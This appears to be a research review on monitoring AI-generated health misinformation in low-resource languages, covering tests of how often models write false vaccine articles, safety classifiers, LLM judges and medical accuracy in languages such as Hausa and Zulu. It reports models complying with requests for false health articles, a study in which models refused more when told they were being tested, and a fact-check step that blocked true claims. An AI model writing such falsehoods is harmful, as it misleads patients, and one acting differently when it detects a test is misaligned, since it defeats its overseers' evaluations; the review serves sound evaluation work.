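# Monitoring AI-generated health misinformation in languages that moderation systems neglect

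## AI-generated health misinformation, neglected languages and what monitoring means

Health misinformation is any health claim that is false or misleading by the best evidence available at the time, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Generative AI models, which produce text, speech, images or video on request, can now produce such claims in most widely spoken languages, but the defences against them work best in English and a handful of others. For example, the same false story about a vaccine may circulate in Hausa in northern Nigeria and in English in London. The worry is that models are less likely to refuse to write the Hausa version, platforms are less likely to remove it and fact-checkers are less likely to respond to it.

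Monitoring means routinely tracking which false health claims circulate, in which languages and how widely, so that somebody can respond while a response still helps. It differs from moderation, where a platform decides what to do about a particular post, and from testing, where researchers prompt a model and grade the output. Public health agencies already do a version of it called social listening, in which they routinely collect and analyse what people say and ask about health, online and offline. Much of that work concerns what the World Health Organization (WHO) calls an infodemic, an excess of information, some of it false, during a health emergency. Bandeira, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Viewpoint on the Intersection Among Health Information, Misinformation, and Generative AI Technologies*, describe how people who cannot find an answer from a credible source become more open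 to false ones. They call this gap an information void. Languages with few health pages online presumably have many information voids.

Many writers reserve the word disinformation for falsehoods that someone spreads deliberately. This distinction is hard to apply to AI-generated text. Bandeira and colleagues point out that a false sentence from a model may result partly from the user's prompt, the training data, weak safeguards or the model's tendency to invent. Monitors would make little progress if they had to establish intent first, so it is more practical to start from the claim.

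### Three sources of false claims

A claim is AI-generated when a model produced all or most of its text, audio, images or video. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this alone does not make the claim false. A synthetic patient in a training exercise, for example, misleads nobody. Models produce false claims in three ways, which need different remedies.

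The simplest case is a person asking a model for a falsehood. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) assembled 440 such requests from claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false. One asks for an article stating that the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, causes infertility. A model saves the person asking a lot of work. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which Menz and colleagues used a public model to produce 102 misleading articles on vaccines and e-cigarettes, totalling over 17,000 words, in 65 minutes. The speed of production does not show whether anyone would have read or believed the articles.

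A model can also give a wrong answer to an honest question. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two Hausa speakers graded the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer down to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that can run on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The one large commercial model fell from 2.00 to 1.75. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early encourages drug resistance. The question is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help this patient. The study is small, at 128 responses, and most of the small models date from 2024,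 but the gap between them and the commercial model is wide.

Machine translation can also introduce errors into sound advice. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families on pandemic-related sentences. They scored the results on two measures of overlap with a human translator's wording, and called a system usable for a language if it passed a threshold on both. For translation into Hausa, the best system passed only one, a result they class as borderline. Every system did markedly better translating from low-resource languages into English than from English into those languages, which is the direction most official health advice needs. For the weakest languages, such as Dinka in South Sudan, they interpret the language models' very low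 scores as a sign of hallucination, meaning that the models produced content with no basis in the original.

A translation can match nearly every word of a reference translation and still get the dose wrong, so studies that check directly for dangerous errors are more useful than overlap scores. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites one such study of hospital discharge instructions, in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

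For a monitor, the practical difference is where the falsehood ends up. Someone who asks for a false article probably means to publish it, while a wrong answer or a bad translation may reach only one patient, who acts on it without posting about it.

### Low-resource and neglected languages

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, which are collections of examples that people have tagged (as false or accurate, say, or as threatening) so that a model can learn the difference. It may still have tens of millions of speakers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, to Somali, with 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the two main catalogues of language datasets, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two entries.

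Joshi and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by their number of Wikipedia pages (unlabelled text) and catalogue entries (labelled data). The table gives their count for each class. Some of the examples come from *OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026), which lists the class of most of the 37 languages in its speech dataset.

| Class | What the language has | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
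|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Virtually no digital text | Warlpiri, Haitian Creole | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Igbo, Nepali | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Bengali, Urdu | 28 | 1.1 billion |
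| 4, "Underdogs" | A great deal of text, less labelled data | Russian, Hindi, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

"Low-resource" usually means classes 0 to 2, though the boundaries between classes are not firm. When Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) repeated the classification in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* with a third catalogue, Hugging Face, 87 languages changed class, nearly all of them upwards. Azerbaijani moved from class 1 to class 4. The classes also group very different languages together. Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and is available in Google Translate and Facebook's menus, is in class 1 with Gorontalo, an endangered Indonesian language that has a million speakers and is available in neither.

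Hausa is a low-resource language with many speakers. Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *HausaNLP*, estimate that 120 million people speak it as a first language and 80 million more as a second. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation benchmark, gives a lower figure of over 94 million. Yet when Muhammad and colleagues surveyed the data available for training detection tools, they found about 800 social media posts for spotting threats and a corpus of 2,600 real and fake news articles, in which health was one of several topics.

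A neglected language gets little moderation, fact-checking or safety testing for the number of people who use it. This neglect depends on where companies and funders spend their money. In *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, Erdocia and Walsh (2026) relay a report, based on internal Facebook documents, that some 87% of the budget for classifying misinformation went to English. The rest had to cover every other language, including Spanish, Japanese, Hindi and Bengali. The figure is second-hand and some years old, but it illustrates how a language can have abundant text and hundreds of millions of speakers while very little money goes into checking what circulates in it.

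A model's behaviour does not follow the classes neatly either. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write false articles, it complied almost every time in Urdu (class 3) and refused more often in Igbo (class 1). They suspect that the model's Igbo is too limited for it to attempt the task, which would make the refusals accidental.

### The route of one claim

In October 2023, Nigeria began offering the HPV vaccine free to girls aged 9 to 14. *No, HPV Vaccine Won’t Make You Infertile*, an article from the Nigerian news outlet HumAngle, reports that Hausa voice recordings against the vaccine then spread widely on WhatsApp in the north. One speaker said the injections would give girls HIV, and another said they were permanent birth control. HumAngle attributes the recordings to a man and two women and does not mention AI, but an AI model could generate the next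 such claim.

Suppose someone asks a model in Hausa for an article saying that the vaccine makes girls infertile. Two safeguards are meant to prevent the model from writing it. The first is the model's training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on example requests paired with preferred answers, which are refusals when the request is harmful. People or other models then rate its new answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answers that are rated highly. If few of the examples are in Hausa, whether the model refuses depends on how well what it learned from English examples carries over.

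The second safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels the prompt or the reply safe or unsafe so that the service can block unsafe text. Its usefulness depends on the categories of harm it covers. Khan and colleagues found that many false claims about public health fit none of the categories in Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier, which labeled them safe. They did not test Hausa, but in Igbo, another major Nigerian language, the classifier flagged 9.1% of their prompts, compared with 42.6% in English.

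If the user is on a commercial chatbot, only the AI company can observe both the request and the reply, within whatever limits it sets on keeping and reading conversations. The company loses track of the article once the user copies it out of the chat window. If the user runs a downloaded model on a laptop, like the small ones that Gabriel and colleagues tested, no outside party can observe the exchange.

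The user now posts the article publicly on a social network. Large platforms moderate in two layers. Automated systems scan new posts and score how likely each is to break a rule. They act alone on the clearest cases and send doubtful ones, along with posts that users report, to human reviewers. For this post, the automated systems need Hausa examples to learn from, and the reviewers need to read Hausa. Where either is missing, platforms can leave harmful posts up and remove legitimate ones. Erdocia and Walsh note both problems in systems tuned to dominant languages. Some platforms also have Community Notes, which volunteers write and which appear under a post only when raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

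The platform can see the post, the account behind it and how many people it reached. Fact-checkers and the health ministry can see it too if they search in the right language. WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report* (2025) tracked doubts about measles vaccination in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Niger through 15 posts, 487 comments and 112 shares. The keywords it lists for that search are all English, although French is the official language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Hausa is a major language in Nigeria and Niger. Private groups are harder to monitor. Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, found the infertility claim in a closed Facebook group for mothers, where members were advising each other against the vaccine. None of these observers can see the original prompt. They can establish that the claim is false, but they can usually only guess that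 a model wrote it.

Then somebody turns the post into a voice note, either by reading it aloud or by using a speech model. Guzmán and colleagues trained and released synthetic voices for all 37 of their languages, including Hausa, for which they had about 100 hours of recorded scripture. The note goes out on WhatsApp, a closed messaging network where outsiders cannot read messages between people or groups. WhatsApp cannot read or scan the messages either, because it uses end-to-end encryption: the sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipients' phones hold the key to unscramble it. The company can still tell which accounts are in contact and when.

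At this stage, only the people who receive the claim can hear it. They may notice a label that WhatsApp attaches to heavily forwarded messages. GhanaFact, a fact-checking site, came across an eight-minute video tagged "Forwarded Many Times" in which a doctor claimed that vaccines cause infertility in Africa. The operator learns of such a message if a recipient reports it, and a fact-checker learns of it if a recipient sends it to a tipline, an account that collects suspicious messages and replies to them. The health ministry may learn of it only from its effects. A school administrator told Dubawa that parents had contacted the school about a "lethal injection" before the campaign arrived, and that four of its girls eventually took the vaccine. Dubawa thought that such beliefs had formed offline, where social media monitoring would not have detected them.

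### What each kind of evidence can show

No observer sees the whole route, so evidence about it comes in pieces. Controlled tests cover the beginning. Researchers give a model the same request or question in several languages and count refusals or errors. This shows how the model responds, but not what people do with its answers. The larger tests rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a human. Khan and colleagues compared their judge with human labels and found it right about 90% of the time. Their test set also mixes health claims with political and economic ones, so its overall rates do not measure health misinformation alone. This problem recurs across the literature.

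Investigations of public posts prove that AI-generated health content is circulating and show what it looks like, but investigators find what they search for, so these studies are a poor guide to how common it is. Platform records can give the number of moderators or removals for each language, but the company decides what to count and publish. Interviews with moderators help fill in what the records leave out. Lists of fact-checking programmes show which languages have any fact-checkers. Samples from WhatsApp groups and tiplines include encrypted messages that outsiders can't otherwise see, but they come from people who agreed to share their messages or chose to forward one, and those people may not be typical.

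Health agencies, by contrast, start with what people are asking and believing. WHO's six-step method for managing infodemics collects this information from clinics and community meetings as well as the internet. It can pick up a rumour that never appeared in a public post, but a health worker who hears the rumour from a parent will seldom know whether a person or a model made it up.

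## Tests of whether models refuse to write false claims in different languages

The main figure in a refusal test is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. It is hard to measure because models sometimes decline and then help anyway, or produce text too broken to be useful, and whoever scores the responses has to recognise these cases as readily in Igbo or Telugu as in English.

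### Compliance by language

Khan and colleagues' GlobalLies, a set of 440 requests, is the test closest to the problem of false health claims. Its requests are based on claims that circulated in 2025 in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. For each region, a person from that region chose 50 to 60 claims that could do harm. The team then translated the requests by hand so that all 440 exist in Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu, and no language has an easier set than another.

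GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, a Meta model that anyone can download, each gave 3,520 answers to the requests. Native speakers marked each answer as complied or refused. People find this judgement easy, and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on a trial batch of 100 answers.

The models generally complied least often in English. Llama 3.3 wrote more than 97% of the articles in Nepali, whichever region the claim came from, and GPT-4o often wrote all of them in Urdu. For claims from Nigeria, Llama 3.3 complied with 69% of the requests in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. For claims from Cameroon, GPT-4o complied with 77% in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu.

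The English figures are still poor. Khan and colleagues also collected 400 true claims, and Llama 3.3 wrote articles on nearly all of them. The model seems to write up almost anything as a news article, with some exceptions for false claims in English and fewer in most other languages.

The usual explanation is a shortage of safety training outside English. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, such training is rare in other languages and covers only a few high-resource ones. A literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), finds that what a model learns in English carries over best to languages that were common in its pretraining text. The review also describes research in which refusals in different languages showed similar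 patterns in the model's internal activity. If that is right, a model may fail to refuse in Nepali because the request does not trigger a refusal response it already has, which should be easier to fix than the lack of one.

This explanation suggests that models behave less safely in languages with fewer resources. GlobalLies only partly supports this. One exception is GPT-4o's lower compliance in Igbo, which has the least digital text of the eight languages. Khan and colleagues also compared each language's compliance rate with its share of mC4, a large public collection of web text in many languages, and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence, because with only eight languages a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Still, the amount of text alone would not have predicted how the languages ranked by compliance.

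The gap also appears in European languages that have far more text than Igbo. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) had 16 downloadable models write social media posts in ten languages about six false narratives on politics and health. About 19% of the English texts contained a safety message, such as a refusal, compared with 13% in Ukrainian, 11% in German and 5% in Hungarian. Half the requests asked for a post arguing against the false narrative, which there is no reason to refuse, so these figures understate the share for the harmful requests. The comparison between languages is still fair because each had the same mix of requests. Macko does not separate the health narratives from the political ones.

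### Broken text that passes for a refusal

If GPT-4o's refusals in Igbo were accidental, they fit a wider pattern that Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied in *AFRIGUARD* and called incidental non-assistance. This is when a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is incoherent, incomplete, off topic or in the wrong language. For example, a model that answers a request for a false vaccine article with half a paragraph of meaningless Hausa has done no damage, but it has not identified the request as harmful.

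AfriGuard covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For each language, the team used xAI's Grok 3 to draft about 500 scenarios set in a country where people speak that language, such as fraudsters posing as an aid agency in Goma. Each scenario has two harmless requests and two harmful ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests safe or unsafe and corrected the machine translations. The team kept back half of the nearly 2,000 requests per language for testing.

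An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored each model's answers out of 100. The safety score in the table below rises when a model declines harmful requests and when it helps with harmless ones, so it is not a refusal rate. Language quality measures whether the answer is coherent, complete and in the language of the request. The figures for African languages are averages over all ten, and the English figures come from translations of the same requests.

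| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

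GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash are commercial models, and the other four are free to download. The gap between English and the African languages is about two points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. Safety and language quality tend to fall together. Azime and colleagues warn that counting refusals without checking the quality of the text may overestimate safety in low-resource languages.

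Macko's results have some of the same problem. The study's LLM judges found what Macko calls noise in 2% of the English texts, 19% of the German texts and about a third of the texts in the other eight languages. A low count of usable false posts in Estonian might therefore be due more to the models' weak Estonian than to their safeguards.

When a model fails to produce usable false claims only because it writes a language poorly, that protection disappears once the model learns the language properly. Macko tested two generations of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. The older one, Llama 3.1, wrote in the requested language about 71% of the time, and roughly 32% of its texts contained a safety message. Llama 3.3 wrote in the right language virtually every time, but only about 1% of its texts contained a safety message. Poor language ability also means that honest users get the same broken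 text when they ask how to take their medicine.

Further training can turn some of these accidents into real refusals. When Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on pairs of requests and suitable answers from their data, its safety score in the African languages rose from 50.3 to 68.7. The score of AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, which its developers had already adapted to African languages, rose from 50.5 to 73.9. Training the models to label the request and name the type of harm before answering helped Tiny Aya Earth almost as much, but lowered AfriqueQwen's score from 50.5 to 38.5.

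AfriGuard has no separate category for false health claims. It groups dangerous health recommendations with risky financial advice and harmful life decisions, and it places coordinated misinformation under political and societal manipulation. A request for an article against a vaccine could fall into either category. The scores are therefore good evidence of how models handle harmful requests in African languages, but only indirect evidence of how they handle vaccine rumours.

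### Claims about people and claims about countries

The country a claim is about matters, as well as the language of the request. To measure this, Khan and colleagues replaced the country, city or person in each request with a blank and filled it with names from 195 countries. One template asks for an article about two cases in a given country of Marburg virus, which causes a severe fever similar to Ebola. Filling in the names produced 83,660 requests in each language. Only Llama 3.3 wrote articles for the main run, because GPT-4o would have cost too much. Llama 3.3 also graded the answers, because there were 669,280 of them.

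In English, Llama 3.3 complied with about 65% of requests about Australia, the United States or the United Kingdom, and with 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Compliance tended to be lower for countries with higher scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Khan and colleagues use the index as a stand-in for how well the training data covers a country. The correlation in English was −0.355, which accounts for about an eighth of the variation between countries. It was a little stronger in French (−0.42), weaker in Igbo (−0.15) and not statistically significant in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu.

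A model is presumably more likely to detect a false claim about a place that appears often in its training data. If so, speaking English does not protect a country from false stories written by models. English is an official language of Eswatini, yet English requests for a false story were more likely to succeed for Eswatini than for Britain.

The large run also complicates the ranking of languages. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 complied with two kinds of request, averaged over all countries. The last column gives the share of all requests that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier flagged as unsafe.

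| Language | Compliance, claims about a country | Compliance, claims about a public figure | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 41% | 42.6% |
| French | 70% | 37% | 37.8% |
| Farsi | 62% | 58% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 76% | 62% | 9.1% |
| Urdu | 74% | 68% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 80% | 69% | 46.7% |
| Nepali | 81% | 76% | 42.2% |
| Turkish | 90% | 83% | 33.8% |

For claims about a public figure, Llama 3.3 was far more cautious in English and French than in the other six languages. For claims about a country, it complied more often in English than in four of the other seven languages (Farsi, French, Urdu and Igbo). This conflicts with the human-graded results, where compliance was lowest in English. Native speakers did not grade the large run, so errors by the judge may explain part of the conflict.

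The distinction matters for health because many false health claims name no person whom they could defame. The two health templates that Khan and colleagues print, one on Marburg virus and one on the HPV vaccine, each name a country. If most health claims resemble those two, models may seldom refuse to write them even in English, and the gap between languages may be narrower than the headline result suggests. Two examples are weak evidence for this, and the published results group claims by the kind of name they contain, not by topic. Khan and colleagues cite one figure for health alone, from Hussain and colleagues (2025), who found that models complied with 86% of 109 requests for healthcare misinformation. The title of that work calls the requests jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), so the figure is not comparable with the rates for plain requests.

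### Classifiers and web searches

A safety classifier can catch some of the requests that a model would not refuse, but its performance varies by language, as the last column of the table shows. Llama Guard 3 flagged half the requests in Urdu, where GPT-4o refused almost none, so a classifier may be most effective in the languages where a model refuses least.

Even the better figures probably overstate how well the classifier detects false health claims. Two earlier versions of Llama Guard flagged only 4.2% and 6.1% of the English requests. Khan and colleagues attribute the jump to 42.6% mainly to a new defamation category, which does not cover false claims about vaccines. Adding a misinformation category might not be enough either, because the classifier would have to identify which claims are false. When Khan and colleagues gave Google's ShieldGemma classifier a written rule against claims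 that are demonstrably false or contradict scientific consensus, it flagged 6% of the requests in English and none in Igbo.

Classifiers also struggle in African languages with harms that are easier to recognise. Azime and colleagues tested a range of classifiers on sorting requests into safe and unsafe. Nearly half scored about 53% or lower on F1, a measure that is lowered by both missed harms and false alarms. Since half the requests were safe and half unsafe, that is little better than guessing. Llama Guard tended to miss harmful requests, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. Model size does not seem to be the problem, since the team's own classifier, which has 270 million parameters and was trained on African data, performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

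Developers do not always test how well classifiers work in different languages. OpenAI's *Technical report* on gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that applies whatever policy its operator writes, describes tests in 14 languages, but they used general knowledge questions in a chat setting. OpenAI notes that the results do not directly measure how well the model classifies content. A health agency that wrote a policy on vaccine claims and used the model to apply it to posts in Swahili would have to run its own tests.

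Neither refusal training nor a classifier can solve the problem raised by the Marburg request. An article about two cases of the disease is news in a country with an outbreak and a false alarm in the country next door, and a model cannot tell which from training data that ended months ago. Khan and colleagues therefore tried having the model look the claim up, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Llama 3.3 turned each request into a search query, and a search service returned the five most relevant web pages, leaving out sites with a poor reputation. The model wrote the article only if it judged from those pages that the claim was factual.

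The check cut the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones. Llama 3.3 wrote up almost all of the 400 true claims without a search, but far fewer once it had to find support for them. Khan and colleagues think the model treated a lack of clear confirmation as a sign of falsehood. Their instructions may have made this worse. They told it to answer "factual" if the pages supported the claim and "non-factual" if they contradicted it, with no option for pages that did neither.

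The check's accuracy depended on what was online. It was often most accurate when the language of the search matched the region of the claim, as with Nepali searches for claims from Nepal. It did best on claims about the United States and remained inaccurate throughout in Igbo. Such a safeguard would probably work reasonably well against the claim that vaccines cause infertility, which fact-checkers in many countries have answered. But in a language with few health pages, it could stop a clinic from writing a true notice about a local outbreak, making an information void harder to fill.

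### How reliable LLM judges are across languages

Most of these results depend on an LLM judge at some point. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of a joint exercise in which a central question was whether such a judge can stand in for native speakers. Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They produced over 6,000 new translations of prompts for the tests. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking.

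An LLM judge first marked each answer as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not. Human annotators then reviewed the answers and overruled the judge when they disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable; the report does not identify which was which. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. On privacy, they did worse in English than in several other languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in a single category, so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

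These gaps are smaller than many of those in GlobalLies, but they concern different harms, and none of the five categories covers health misinformation. A model that usually refuses to help with money laundering may still write most of the false news articles requested of it, as Llama 3.3 did even in English. The exercise is therefore reassuring about crime but provides very little evidence about vaccine misinformation. Its guidelines may even have been lenient towards misinformation. The Cantonese annotator had to accept an answer that gave useful detail on making a fake video of a public figure to spread false news, because the answer included a warning. The annotator questioned whether that was right.

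The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In each of the other four languages, including Swahili, it disagreed on 5% or less. The judge was therefore least reliable in Japanese, which has abundant digital text. The disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

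The judge's errors often leaned toward accepting harmful answers. The Japanese team published a full comparison for 800 answers to one set of prompts. The judge passed 59 of the 111 answers that annotators found unacceptable, so relying on it alone would have missed more than half of the harmful answers. It never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. Across the languages, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, which the judge tended to accept.

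The judge also had trouble recognising refusals. In Farsi, where a flat "no" can seem rude, the models often explained themselves before declining, and the judge frequently missed refusals that did not come at the start. In Swahili, it missed at least one refusal that opened with an apology and a plain statement that the model could not help. In French, the annotators noticed a version of incidental non-assistance, in which answers passed as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request.

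The automated scores showed none of this. An earlier account of the same exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), reports that automated results looked fairly similar across languages until experts read the answers and found discrepancies, especially in Telugu and Farsi. The human review also had weaknesses. One person reviewed all the Farsi answers, and the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have swayed their judgments towards it.

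Judges do better with simpler questions, and it is easier to decide whether a model wrote the article or declined than whether an answer is acceptable. The judge in GlobalLies usually agreed with the human annotators, though less often in Igbo. The simpler question is an advantage in tests of false health claims because the judge does not need to know any medicine if a checked source has already established that the claim is false.

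The judge in AfriGuard had a harder task, but human reviewers agreed with its ratings of safety and language quality for 95% of answers in Amharic, 94% in Swahili and 87% in Yoruba. However, the reviewers could already see the label they were asked to accept or reject, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. The judge also came from the same family as the top-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which could have biased its ratings in that model's favour. Vij and colleagues chose a judge unrelated to the models they tested to avoid that kind of bias.

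Finding a model to act as judge was difficult because some models' safeguards prevented them from grading harmful material. In trials for AfriGuard, Claude Fable 5 failed to return a verdict on 63% of the unsafe requests in English and 71% of those in African languages. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 5% and 36%. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it almost always returned a verdict. If researchers drop the cases that a judge blocks, they lose a larger share of the harmful requests in African languages than in English, which makes the comparison between languages unreliable.

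### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all date from 2024. The institutes had finished their tests by February 2025, almost a year before the full report came out. AfriGuard includes much newer models, and GPT-5.6 Luna's results suggest that a well-resourced company can nearly close the gap in ten African languages, at least for harmful requests in general. Outright refusals of honest medical questions are rare. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 1.5% of them in Swahili, 2.0% in Zulu and none in English, and that newer commercial models refused almost none in any language.

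Companies also publish their own tests, but seldom in a form that would show whether a language has been neglected. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the requests without any standing instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer site. Both figures pool the seven languages, so if each language had an equal share of the requests, the model could have scored 100% in six languages and only 63% in the seventh and still averaged 94.67%. There is no reason to think that this happened, but a reader could not tell if it had. None of the seven is a low-resource language, and the card has no separate result for health misinformation.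 OpenAI also reports that its tests of disallowed content for GPT-5 cover multiple languages.

More detailed results exist for some downloadable models from 2025, and they differ by model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. When the prompt indicated ordinary use, Google's Gemma 3 refused 71.9% of the requests in English and 93.0% in Kannada, which has far fewer resources. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused more often in English (80.9%) than in Kannada (63.8%). The refusal rates alone cannot show whether Gemma 3 was more careful in Kannada or understood less of it.

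The same experiment suggests that refusal tests may overstate safety. All four models refused more often, in every language tested, when the prompt stated that they were being tested. Qwen3's refusal rate rose to 91.5% in English and 88.9% in Kannada, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to less than three. The prompts were general harmful requests, not requests for false health claims, and few tests tell the model so plainly that it is being tested. Still, a model that detects subtler signs of a test could appear equally safe in both languages but refuse far less often when people use it in Kannada outside a test.

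## Tests of how accurately models answer health questions in different languages

When a parent asks a model in Zulu whether a vaccine is safe, the answer may be wrong, leave out something important or make little sense. This is a greater risk than a refusal, which is rare. In tests for these faults, the leading commercial models now do almost as well in Swahili as in English. Many free, downloadable models do far worse, and some can barely answer in Zulu.

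### Accuracy in nine languages

*HealMed* is the most carefully checked of these tests. It has 1,000 items in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The items were first machine-translated from English, and two medical experts fluent in both languages then reviewed each one. The work took two years and involved 23 physicians and other medical experts.

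Of the 1,000 items, 300 are multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. In another 300, the model must judge whether one statement follows from another, such as whether a conclusion about a patient follows from a line in the patient's notes. The other 400 are open questions, half of them sent by members of the public to the US National Library of Medicine.

The table gives results for eight of the 14 models. Accuracy is the average percentage of correct answers across the six sets of multiple-choice and two-statement items. An LLM judge scored the open answers from 1 to 5. The first three models are commercial and the others are free to download. MediPhi is a small model trained for medicine.

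| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Swahili | Accuracy, Zulu | Open answers, English | Open answers, Swahili | Open answers, Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 83% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 85% | 81% | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 82% | 73% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 59% | 48% | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 61% | 50% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
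| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 63% | 36% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77% | 45% | 26% | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| MediPhi | 66% | 30% | 27% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The five commercial models in the study were, on average, only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. That range understates the problem for Zulu speakers, because models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese or Chinese. The five models were 6 to 13 points less accurate in Zulu than in English, and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest, had the largest drop.

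Across 14 models, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. In Zulu, one version of Qwen3 correctly answered only one of 75 questions from a Spanish medical exam. Guessing would have got about 15 right, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain the very lowest scores. The model had probably failed to follow the instructions, also in Zulu, to answer with a single letter.

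The three models specialised for medicine still lost 13.6 to 20.8 points in the lower-resource group, so medical training did not close the gap. Age may explain part of the difference between commercial and downloadable models, since the newest downloadable model in the study came out in May 2025 and four of the five commercial ones are more recent. But age cannot explain all of it, because OpenAI's o4-mini came out in the same month as Qwen3 and lost far less.

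### Open questions

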